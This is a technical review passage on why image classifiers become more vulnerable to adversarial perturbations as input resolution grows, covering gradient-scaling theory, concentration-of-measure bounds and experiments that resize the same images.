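Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from the effect of a very small attack on the loss. Write g for the gradient of the loss, a list of d numbers, one for each value in the image. A small change δ alters the loss by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_d δ_d. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker's best move is the step of the fast gradient sign method, which makes every term positive and as large as possible, so

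rise in loss ≈ ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε · ‖g‖₁

Random noise of the same size would raise the loss much less, because about half of its terms would lower the loss and cancel the rest. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself and the loss rises by about ε · ‖g‖₂.

To see how ‖g‖₁ depends on d, suppose the network is a single neuron connected directly to all d inputs. Its weights normally start out random with variance 1/d, so that its output varies by about the same amount however many inputs it has. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, so ‖g‖₁ grows in proportion to d × 1/√d = √d. Goodfellow and colleagues used a similar argument in 2014 but expected damage to grow in proportion to d, because they did not allow for weights getting smaller as the number of inputs grows.

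√d rises from 55 for CIFAR-10 to 388 for ImageNet at 224×224. The same ℓ∞ budget should therefore raise the loss of an untrained network seven times as much on the larger images. Weights of size 1/d would prevent this, but they would also shrink the signal at each layer of a deep network until training failed.

Whether an ℓ2 attack does more damage at higher resolution depends on how its budget is set. The Euclidean length ‖g‖₂ does not grow with d, so a fixed ℓ2 budget does the same damage at every resolution. Simon-Gabriel et al. instead increase the budget by the equal-change rule from the previous section, and damage then grows as √d in every norm.

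Their theorem extends the one-neuron argument to deep networks under these assumptions:

- Every hidden neuron feeds a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the ReLUs switch off half of their inputs regardless of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path from input to output crosses a layer twice.
- The weights are random, with mean zero and variance 2/m for a neuron with m inputs.
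- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input value reaches the output through the same pattern of connections. Convolutional networks satisfy this except near the image's edges.

In the proof, the derivative of an output with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Squaring this sum and averaging over the random weights removes the cross-terms. Each path then contributes a product of factors 2/m × ½ = 1/m, one for each neuron on the way. This product is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the output follows that path, if the walk chooses among each neuron's m incoming connections with equal probability. The walk must end at one of the d inputs, so the probabilities add up to 1. By symmetry, each input has probability 1/d, which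 is also its mean squared derivative, so a typical gradient entry has size 1/√d, whatever the depth or width of the network.

The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose skip connections break the assumption about weights. Average pooling is also an exception, because it gives each of its m inputs a fixed weight of 1/m, much smaller than a random weight of about 1/√m. If a network reduced the image to one value per channel by averaging alone, its gradients would stop growing with d, like those of the block-averaging classifier in the previous section. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks for each of three ways of shrinking the image. The networks with average pooling resisted attacks best, but not as well as the theorem predicted, because training had made their gradients about ten times larger.

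These results are for untrained networks, so the team tested whether training changes them. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels on a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each of the four sizes. After ordinary training, ‖g‖₁ still grew in proportion to √d and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same at every size. Adversarial training with PGD slowed the growth, and strong enough training stopped it, at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall. For a given clean accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes, as would be expected if each image were first shrunk back to 32×32.

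Copied pixels add no detail, so the team also built a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet pictures at 256×256 and made smaller versions of them. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way as with the copied pixels. But adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size pictures than on the shrunken ones, so real detail seems to help them.

The attacks in these resolution experiments were very weak. Their ℓ∞ budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image and about a fortieth of the usual 8/255. A linear approximation to the loss works best for changes this small. The team found that it also held up well at 1.3/255 on ordinary CIFAR-10, but the √d rule is less certain at the budgets most researchers use. A rise in loss also doesn't always change the predicted label, and a network that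 separates its classes by a wide margin can still classify an image correctly after a larger rise.

### Most points lie near a boundary

The geometric argument starts from the fact that nearly every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator, whichever way the equator is drawn. On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere plus a strip 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) wide just south of the equator covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the equivalent region leaves out less than two ten-millionths of the surface. This is because the squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere must add up to 1, so with 3,072 of them a typical coordinate is only about 0.018 in magnitude.

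Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Adding a strip around the border of any other region that covers half the sphere expands it at least as much as adding a strip of the same width expands a half-sphere. So if a classifier assigns a class at most half of the sphere, almost every point on the sphere is within 0.1 of a point outside that class.

Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube instead. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a similar result there. Pick a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density that this class's images reach anywhere, where U = 1 means that they spread evenly over the cube and a large U means that they crowd together somewhere. For a random image from the class, the probability that the classifier already mislabels it, or that an ℓ2 change of at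 most ε can make it do so, is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The exponent comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a slip in the original statement.

The input dimension is missing from this formula, which is why large images look so exposed. For U = 1, an ℓ2 change of 1 is enough for 99.3% of images at any resolution. That is a typical change of 4.6/255 per value on CIFAR-10 but only 0.66/255 on ImageNet. Replacing ε² with d · MSE makes the dependence explicit:

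1 − U · exp(−π · d · MSE) / (2π · √(d · MSE))

If the MSE stays fixed and U stays bounded, the exponential term vanishes as d grows and the probability approaches 1. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 gives the same MSE as a budget of 3.5 on ImageNet. With U = 1, the guaranteed fraction of vulnerable images at these budgets is about 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and about 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ on ImageNet. The guaranteed fraction is positive only when U is below about 7 on CIFAR-10 and below about 10¹⁸ on ImageNet.

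Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to targeted attacks. If the target label's region fills at least a thousandth of the cube, moving an image into it requires an extra ℓ2 distance of at most about 1.5, whatever the resolution. This extra distance becomes negligible per pixel as the number of pixels grows, though the result again relies on a bounded U.

The theorem is nearly useless for ℓ∞ budgets, the most common kind in the field. The same formula applies, but ε is the largest change to a single value, and at 8/255 the bound it gives is below zero. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some regions of the cube do expand this slowly under ℓ∞ changes, so a better proof would not help much.

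There is also good reason to doubt that U stays bounded. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph become more alike as resolution increases, so images occupy a shrinking part of the cube. Shafahi's team worked out the case where small images are enlarged b times. Every possible classifier of the enlarged images is vulnerable to ℓ2 changes of bε with a certain probability if and only if every possible classifier of the originals is vulnerable to changes of ε with the same probability. Enlargement makes U grow just fast enough to cancel the effect of d. Shafahi's team concludes that image complexity matters more than the number of pixels, and supports this with experiments on enlarged handwritten digits.

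A classifier could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by answering "don't know" on most of the cube, but an attacker could still do harm by pushing images into that region.

### Classes that take up almost no volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reversed the argument by asking what must be true of the images if a robust classifier exists. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of its images lie in a set whose volume is at most C · exp(−dε), for some constant C. Malekzadeh Goradel's team renamed the property localisation because the original term is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.

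Pal's team proved that if some classifier resists ℓ2 changes of size ε on nearly all images, at least one class must be localised, and all must be if the classes are equally common. This is because an image is safe only if it lies at least ε inside its class's region, and in high dimensions that inner part holds very little of the region's volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. Since people recognise photographs despite small changes, Pal's team infer that photographs are probably localised.

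The team's second theorem adds a separation condition, because two localised classes might still occupy the same small set. It assumes that nearly all of each class's images lie in that class's own small set, and that few of them fall within 2ε of another class's set. A classifier can then extend each class's region by a margin of ε around its set, and it will be robust except on the few images where the sets come too close.

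The team constructed an example on the sphere to show that this escapes the earlier bounds. One class lies within 0.1 of a point P, with a density that rises without limit towards P. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Shafahi's bound places no limit on robustness here because U is infinite, and a flat cut through the sphere separates the classes robustly. The first class's distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can flip only about a tenth of that class, however large d is. The result guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but gives no general way to find one by training.

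Real images do appear to be localised. Malekzadeh Goradel's team drew the smallest box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the class's principal directions of variation, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d

If λ stays above zero as d grows, the volume falls exponentially. The experiments used three datasets: vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes of food (Food-30) and pictures from ten AI image generators (ResynthDB).

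| Average λ | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, single classes | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, whole dataset | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, single classes | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, whole dataset | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, single classes | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, whole dataset | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

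These values make Shafahi's bound uninformative. A class inside a box of volume exp(−λd) must have a U of at least exp(λd), which is about 10¹⁰⁶⁷ for VegSeed at 32×32. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the bound is informative only if U is below about 7. The bound could be informative only if π · MSE were larger than λ, which for λ = 0.80 means a typical change of half the full pixel range, too large to count as a small perturbation.

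The exact values of λ are less reliable than this conclusion. A box in d dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than d images, and VegSeed has only 300 per class, so the team made at least 30,000 flipped, rotated, cropped or otherwise altered versions for each class. At 96×96, d is 27,648, so the images barely outnumber the dimensions and the box is too thin in some directions. If the images were independent and random, this effect would explain only about 0.4 of the 2.1 rise in VegSeed's λ. But a hundred versions of the same photograph are far from independent, so the effect could explain more of the rise.

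Most of the shrinkage is also common to all classes. At 96×96, λ is 2.91 for a VegSeed class and 2.31 for the whole dataset. All photographs of seeds have smooth areas and similar neighbouring pixels, which shrinks the volume they occupy without moving pumpkin seeds further from gourd seeds. In the extreme case of enlarged copies, repeated pixels confine the images to a flat slice of the cube with no volume, yet by Shafahi's theorem the best achievable robustness per pixel is unchanged. Robustness depends on the separation between classes, which Malekzadeh Goradel's team consider generally intractable to measure for real images. Their attacks on trained networks, covered in the next section, did get easier as resolution increased.

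### Measuring concentration on MNIST and CIFAR-10

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) searched, without using volumes, for a set of images that a classifier could get wrong. The set had to contain at least a minimum share of the dataset, with as few other images as possible within ε of it. If concentration of measure were the main problem, expanding any set of that minimum size by ε would take in most of the dataset.

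For ℓ∞ budgets, the team covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the numbers of boxes and images increase. The results below are for CIFAR-10 test images.

| ℓ∞ budget | Share in the error set | Share within reach of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| 4/255 | 6.1% | 13.7% |
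| 8/255 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| 16/255 | 5.3% | 28.8% |

Concentration therefore does not rule out a classifier that errs on about 6% of clean images and 18% of attacked ones at 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues made more errors on clean images, so the team repeated the search with a larger error set. They found that 29% of images were within the attack budget of that set, while the network's actual error rate under attack was 53%. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.49, the error set expanded only from 5.1% to 5.8% of images. The gap was small on MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 handwritten digits, where the estimated limit at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 was 8.3% and Mądry's network had an error rate of 10.7%.

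Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that something other than concentration must explain much of the vulnerability on CIFAR-10. The 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues supports this conclusion, because it cut the error rate at 8/255 to about 26%. The search may have missed better error sets, in which case concentration limits robustness even less. But there may be no training method that can produce a classifier with exactly the errors in such a set. The measurements also stop at 3,072 dimensions, so they cannot show whether concentration matters more for ImageNet.

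### Changing n pixels out of n²

One theorem assumes nothing about how photographs are distributed, because it counts every possible image. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) consider all n×n images with a fixed number of bits per value. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images. At most one class can be too large to qualify. They proved that in any interesting class, less than 2 · exp(−2c²) of the images keep their class under every change of cn + 2 pixels. Setting this bound to 1% gives c ≈ 1.63 and the following numbers.

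| Image size | Pixels | Changes that suffice for 99% of a class | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 54 | 5.3% |
| 224×224 | 50,176 | 366 | 0.7% |

The proof treats images as points in a network and links any two that differ in one place. In such a network, any set that is not too large grows quickly as one adds its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. If many images in a class were many steps from any image outside it, the set grown from them would still fit inside the class, so the class would have to be larger than it is.

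No general theorem could give a much smaller bound. Suppose a classifier adds up all the values in an image and answers "bright" or "dark". The sum for a random image typically differs from the halfway point by an amount proportional to n, so an attacker needs a number of changes proportional to n to flip most images. Dai and Gifford also give ℓ2 versions of their bound. When the gradations of colour are very fine, a constant ℓ2 distance is enough at any resolution, which agrees with Shafahi's result for U = 1.

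However, "most images in a class" refers to all possible images, and almost all of these look like television static. Even a class labelled "frog" could consist mainly of static that the classifier classifies as frogs. A classifier could therefore be perfectly robust on every photograph ever taken without contradicting the theorem. The changes can also be obvious, since each chosen pixel may go from black to white.

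Dai and Gifford accept that the theorem applies to people too. If a person labels some images and leaves others, including static, unlabelled, then most of the images they label must be a short distance from images they would leave unlabelled. For example, a line drawing of a parachute takes up few pixels, yet it adds a parachute to any picture, even to static. A classifier that shares human judgement should change its answer when someone draws a parachute, so complete resistance to changes of n pixels would be a defect.

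### Categories with too many dimensions

A newer explanation centers on the static that networks label with confidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. They collect samples by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is that confident. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill, mainly with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is now the variance of the samples along their i-th principal direction. The ratio equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and d if the variation is equal in every direction.

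The inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. For an ordinary ImageNet network, they filled more than 130,000 of 150,528. Photographs from a single class filled only about 10 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a class that fills most of the dimensions passes close to every point in the cube of possible images, so a small change can move any photograph into it. In their simplified model, where a class is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point to the class falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072 dimensions.

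Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had categories with fewer dimensions, and the ImageNet networks followed the same trend. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, categories had about 250 dimensions, and a person could recognise a horse or a dog in samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional ones. Training can change this kind of dimension, but not the number of pixels. The team see this as the main advantage of their account over theories based on d.

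The correlation between high dimension and vulnerability is weak evidence of cause, because the sampling method partly produces it. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change turns random noise into a confident "cat", so the samples are still almost pure noise and fill nearly every dimension. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave visible structure. High dimension may therefore be a symptom of vulnerability rather than its cause. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it compares every image a network assigns to a class with only the photographs in a dataset, and people would also recognize a cat with a little noise added in any direction. Finally, a squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, far more than the changes of 0.5 or less that fool ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, so the ellipsoid model does not explain why real attacks can be so small.

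### What this means for choosing ε

Each theory implies how to change the perturbation budget as images grow so that attacks stay equally hard. Applied to the CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, the theories give the following budgets for ImageNet at 224×224.

| Assumption | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients grow as in an untrained or ordinarily trained network | 1.1/255 | 0.5 |
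| Strong adversarial training has removed the growth | 8/255 | 3.5 |
| Best possible classifier, images are enlarged copies | 8/255 | 3.5 |
| Concentration bound with the same U on both datasets | no useful answer | 0.5 |

The usual ImageNet budgets again lie between these values, and none of the theories specifically predicts them. The first two rows also show that the predicted budget depends on the network. A budget that makes attacks equally hard for ordinary networks would be far too lenient for adversarially trained ones.

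The theories also can't determine which changes a person would notice. They assume a norm and a budget, then derive how often an attack should succeed. Simon-Gabriel's team describe ε as a threshold of human perception and note that their scaling rule keeps the ratio of image to perturbation constant, but they leave the search for a norm that matches human vision to others. The bounds that hold for every classifier don't solve this problem, because they are either vacuous for real photographs or mostly about static.

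The first-order argument is the most useful in practice because researchers can check it on their own models, by training the same network at two resolutions and comparing the average ‖g‖₁ on test images. If this average grows in proportion to the side length, a fixed ℓ∞ budget becomes a harder test as images get larger, and some of the drop in robust accuracy comes from resolution. The comparison needs test images because Simon-Gabriel's team found that, during training, gradients fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and that the gap widened as √d.

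## Experiments that change the resolution and keep the images

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in much besides image size, so a gap in robustness between them could have several causes. Shafahi and colleagues showed how much other differences can matter by comparing CIFAR-10 with handwritten MNIST digits enlarged from 28×28 to 56×56. Both datasets have ten classes, and their images contain nearly the same number of values (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 3,136 for the enlarged greyscale digits). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Input size can't explain this difference, which the team attributed to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images.

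To isolate the effect of resolution, a researcher needs the same images at several sizes. The methods for producing them don't all change the same things.

| Method | Larger image has more detail | Attacker has more values to change | New network for each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy each pixel into a block | no | yes | yes |
| Add a plain border | no | yes | yes |
| Attack after enlarging instead of before | no | yes | no |
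| Shrink large photographs | yes | yes | yes |
| Feed a trained network larger inputs | yes | yes | no |

Extra detail may help the classifier, while extra values can only help the attacker. The first three methods test the attacker's advantage alone.

### More pixels without more detail

Shafahi's team enlarged digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and trained classifiers on the results. With ordinary training, an attack of a given ℓ2 size fooled these classifiers far more often than it fooled classifiers for the original digits. The same ℓ2 size means a smaller change per pixel in a larger image, so the attack would have succeeded less often if robustness per pixel had stayed the same.

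Adversarial training removed the problem. The ℓ2 size of the perturbation needed to fool a given share of images doubled when the images were enlarged from 28 to 56 pixels per side, and doubled again at 112, so the change per pixel stayed constant, as the team's theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The weakness of the ordinary classifiers therefore came from how they were trained. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, however, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability still grew with image size after adversarial training, although stronger training weakened this growth.

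Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, added pixels in an even simpler way, by putting plain grey borders around MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide enlarges a 28×28 image to 34×34, adding 372 values that contain no information about the digit. As the border widened, the ℓ2 size of a successful attack shrank at first and then levelled off. Attacks limited in ℓ∞ norm also became more effective, both on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures of the same size.

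Their explanation is based on intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the images near a given image vary. Estimates from three methods range from 13 to 38 for MNIST, which has 784 values per image, and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gives a network almost no information about the remaining directions. The network's weights along those directions don't hurt its accuracy on normal images, but an attacker can exploit them.

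Haldar's team proved an upper limit on the size of the attack needed in these unused directions for a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence. As the gap between input dimension and intrinsic dimension grows, the limit falls to zero when measured in ℓ∞ and levels off in ℓ2. The border experiment fits this pattern. The team also suggests that adversarial training helps because attacked images vary in every direction, leaving none unused. They did not test that idea, though the results on enlarged digits agree with it.

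### Attacking before or after the image is enlarged

Many networks accept only large inputs, so software enlarges CIFAR images before passing them to the network. An attacker could alter the small image before this step or the large one after it. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) compared the two approaches.

The attack targeted a detector that flags images unlike those it was trained on. The detector used a Vision Transformer (a network that splits an image into patches) with 384×384 inputs, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. It was supposed to flag CIFAR-10 images as foreign, and the attack altered them to look familiar. Fort measured success by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random foreign image as more foreign than a random familiar one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

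One version of the detector scored images by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes, adjusted for their spread. The relative version subtracted the distance to the training set as a whole. The ℓ∞ budget was 1/255.

| Detector score | No attack | Attack at 32×32, then enlarge | Enlarge, then attack at 384×384 |
|---|---|---|---|
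| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 93.1% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 90.1% | 71.8% |

Both attack columns use the same network and pictures, but an attacker who changes the image after enlargement can alter 442,368 values instead of 3,072. With ordinary linear interpolation, a change of at most 1/255 to the small image is still at most 1/255 after enlargement. An attacker working after enlargement can therefore do almost everything that one working before it can, and can also draw patterns finer than one original pixel, which seem to cause most of the attack's effect.

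Fort found the small images harder to attack at equal ℓ2 sizes too. This is more surprising, because enlarging a change by a factor of 12 can make its ℓ2 size up to 12 times as large. An attacker on the small image can therefore make a larger change at the network's input under the same ℓ2 limit, but still does worse.

The comparison used only 32 attacked images and 30 attack steps of an arbitrarily chosen size, so the percentages are rough, but a gap of 52 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the network enlarges its input, "an attack on CIFAR-10 at 1/255" is an incomplete description, because the result depends heavily on where the attack adds the change.

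*Multi-attacks* (2023) uses a similar design for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. It resizes a CIFAR-10 picture to r×r, adds the attack at that resolution and rescales the result to 224×224, so a researcher can test many values of r on one network.

### Photographs at several sizes

Real photographs contain more detail at larger sizes, which may help the classifier. Haldar's team tested this with two ImageNet classes, dogs and churches, at 64, 128 and 320 pixels on a side. They trained ResNet-18 networks from 30 random starts at each size. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on unattacked images, so differences in accuracy could not distort the comparison.

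The input dimension rose 25-fold from the smallest size to the largest, but the intrinsic dimension barely changed: one method estimated 12 at every size, and the other two rose only from 21 to 23 and from 29 to 31. Under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 16/255, the networks for larger images lost accuracy at smaller perturbations. This suggests that the extra pixels mostly gave the attacker new directions in which to perturb the image. But a dog looks very different from a church even at 64 pixels, so the added detail had little chance to help the networks.

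In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published a much larger experiment. They used the three datasets from their volume estimates and shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side.

| Dataset | Images | Task | Original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 4,500 | name one of 15 kinds of seed | 3,456×4,608 |
| Food-30 | 15,000 | name one of 30 dishes | 512×512 |
| ResynthDB | 17,411 | name which of 10 AI generators made the picture | 1,024×1,024 |

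For each dataset and image size, they trained four kinds of network. Three were convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50), which they first trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The fourth was CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and text. They kept its image encoder frozen and trained a small classifier on top. Each kind had four versions: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and an AI denoiser applied to the input. Across four sizes and three datasets, this made 192 trained models.

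PGD was run with an ℓ2 budget of 1,000, which is too large to limit the attack. It ran until the label changed, for up to 5,000 steps, with a step size tuned to keep the change small. This estimates the smallest successful change for each image. The team then found the MSE that was enough to fool each model on 90% of images. The table gives this MSE in millionths for the most robust of the 16 models at each size.

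| Side length | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 667 | 316 | 71.1 |
| 128 | 100 | 149 | 37.5 |
| 256 | 73.6 | 86.5 | 6.48 |
| 400 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 3.08 |
| Total fall | 15-fold | 6-fold | 23-fold |

The team's curves shift in the same direction at other success rates, so the fall does not depend on the choice of 90%. On Food-30, the required MSE fell with every increase in image size for all 16 combinations of network and defence, not just the best models.

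### The same results as ℓ2 distances

The team concludes that adversarial examples become easier to construct as images get larger. This is true at a fixed MSE, but not necessarily at a fixed ℓ2 distance, which equals √(d · MSE) for input dimension d. The last two columns below come from applying this formula to the published Food-30 figures.

| Side length | Input dimension d | MSE (millionths) | Typical change per value | ℓ2 distance |
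|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 316 | 4.5/255 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 149 | 3.1/255 | 2.71 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 86.5 | 2.4/255 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 56.8 | 1.9/255 | 5.22 |

As the image side grows from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE falls 5.6-fold and the typical change per value falls 2.4-fold, but the ℓ2 distance rises 2.65-fold. It would have risen 6.25-fold if the networks had tolerated the same change per pixel at every size. Attacks are therefore easier at 400 pixels under a fixed per-pixel limit but harder under a fixed ℓ2 limit, so a report that large images are easier to attack needs to state which measure it uses.

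The ℓ2 distance shrinks between these two sizes only if the MSE falls more than 39-fold (6.25²). The MSE doesn't fall that far for any of the 32 combinations of network and defence on VegSeed and Food-30. On ResynthDB it does for seven of the 16 combinations, all of them versions of MobileNet or ResNet-50. For those seven, attacks on larger images are easier by both MSE and ℓ2 distance.

On Food-30, the ℓ2 distance grows roughly with the square root of the side length. This growth rate is between those of the two hypothetical classifiers from the section on converting budgets, one of which averages blocks of pixels while the other keeps one pixel per block. If the same relationship held from 32 to 224 pixels, a CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 would be about as hard to withstand as a budget of 1.4 on the larger images. That is a guess from one dataset, outside the range of sizes tested, but it suggests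 that a budget matched for difficulty could be far below the 3.5 that equal change per pixel gives.

### The most robust model changes with the size

Adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust model on Food-30 at every size. On VegSeed, adversarially trained EfficientNet was the most robust at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the three larger sizes. On ResynthDB, the most robust model was adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256, and CLIP with JPEG compression at 400.

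For VegSeed and ResynthDB, the first results table compares different networks at different image sizes, so the falls in required MSE reflect both changes. For adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the required MSE on VegSeed fell from 242 to 43.2 millionths. This 5.6-fold fall is the same as on Food-30, so most of the 15-fold figure comes from one unusually good EfficientNet at 64 pixels.

On ResynthDB, the switch of networks hides how large the decline was. Adversarially trained MobileNet fell from 71.1 millionths at 64 pixels to 0.208 millionths at 400, a 342-fold drop, and its ℓ2 distance fell from 0.93 to 0.32. It ranked first of the 16 models at 64 pixels but twelfth at 400, behind an undefended EfficientNet, so testing defences only on small images to save time would have led to the wrong choice for larger ones.

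Malekzadeh Goradel's team suggests that ResynthDB is more sensitive because its task depends on weaker cues. The traces that distinguish one image generator from another are probably faint, fine patterns, which shrinking partly erases, while a seed or a plate of food keeps its overall shape. If so, networks at 64 and 400 pixels may use different evidence from the same pictures.

### Other things that changed along with resolution

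Even this design does not hold everything except resolution constant. During adversarial training, the attack took at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had a fixed length, as is usual in ℓ2 PGD, the attack could change an image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 2 at any resolution. That is a typical change of 4.6/255 per value at 64 pixels but only 0.74/255 at 400. The networks for large images may therefore have trained against much weaker attacks per pixel, which would lower the change per pixel they could later withstand.

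This cannot be the whole explanation, because undefended networks declined too. On Food-30, the required MSE for the four undefended networks fell between 6.5-fold and 28-fold. The theory of Simon-Gabriel's team for ordinarily trained networks implies that the ℓ2 distance stays constant, which would make the required MSE fall 39-fold. It fell somewhat less than that, perhaps because the networks had real detail to use and were pretrained on ImageNet.

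The CLIP results need separate treatment because CLIP's encoder works at 224×224, so the software enlarges the 64-pixel and 128-pixel pictures and shrinks the others. The encoder therefore always receives the same number of values, although the amount of detail in the picture varies. Each combination also has only one trained model, so small differences between neighbouring sizes may be due to chance. The team leaves open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or the networks.

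### Targeted attacks

The same team repeated the attacks, this time targeting a wrong label chosen in advance. Averaged over target labels, the required MSE on Food-30 was 3.6 times that of untargeted attacks at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. On VegSeed the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3. On ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels but rose to 3.9 at 400, a rise the team attributes to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. For the hardest target label on Food-30, the ratio fell from 5.5 to 4.4.

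They read these results as support for their theorem that the extra ℓ2 distance needed for a targeted attack is at most a constant at any resolution. Converting the MSE figures gives the following differences between targeted and untargeted ℓ2 distances.

| Dataset | Extra ℓ2 distance at 64 pixels | Extra ℓ2 distance at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.8 | 1.2 |

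The extra distance grew on two of the three datasets. On those two, the gap in MSE narrows only because dividing by d outweighs the growth. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption about how images spread through the cube fails for real photographs, but it makes the agreement look weaker than it does in the MSE figures. Targeted attacks remained feasible at every size for every pair of original and target labels.

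### Detail against the attacker's freedom

Higher resolution usually improves accuracy on clean images, but it also gives the attacker more values to change. Robust accuracy reflects both effects, so it can rise with resolution even if attacks succeed more often. In Malekzadeh Goradel's experiments, models for larger images could be more accurate overall under very small perturbations because their clean accuracy was higher, but they failed almost completely at much smaller perturbations than models for smaller images did.

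Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, got mixed results for this reason, among others. They trained networks on five datasets at three sizes each and attacked them with ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. For undefended networks:

- On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the smallest images (14×14) were almost always the safest.
- On CIFAR-100, the original 32×32 images did better than either 16×16 or 64×64 versions.
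- On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was between 0% and 3.1% at 56, 112 and 224 pixels, too low to reveal any trend.

Pan and Zufelt call 32×32 a "sweet spot" for CIFAR-100 because the network struggles to tell 100 similar classes apart at 16×16, while 64×64 gives the attacker more pixels without adding detail to the image. The point about 16×16 is mainly about clean accuracy, and ranking the resolutions by attack success rate might have given a different order.

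Their CIFAR-10 results are harder to use. Networks trained from scratch on the resized images never got above 65% accuracy, so Pan and Zufelt started from the weights of the 32×32 network. They suspected that the resulting networks underfitted the new sizes.

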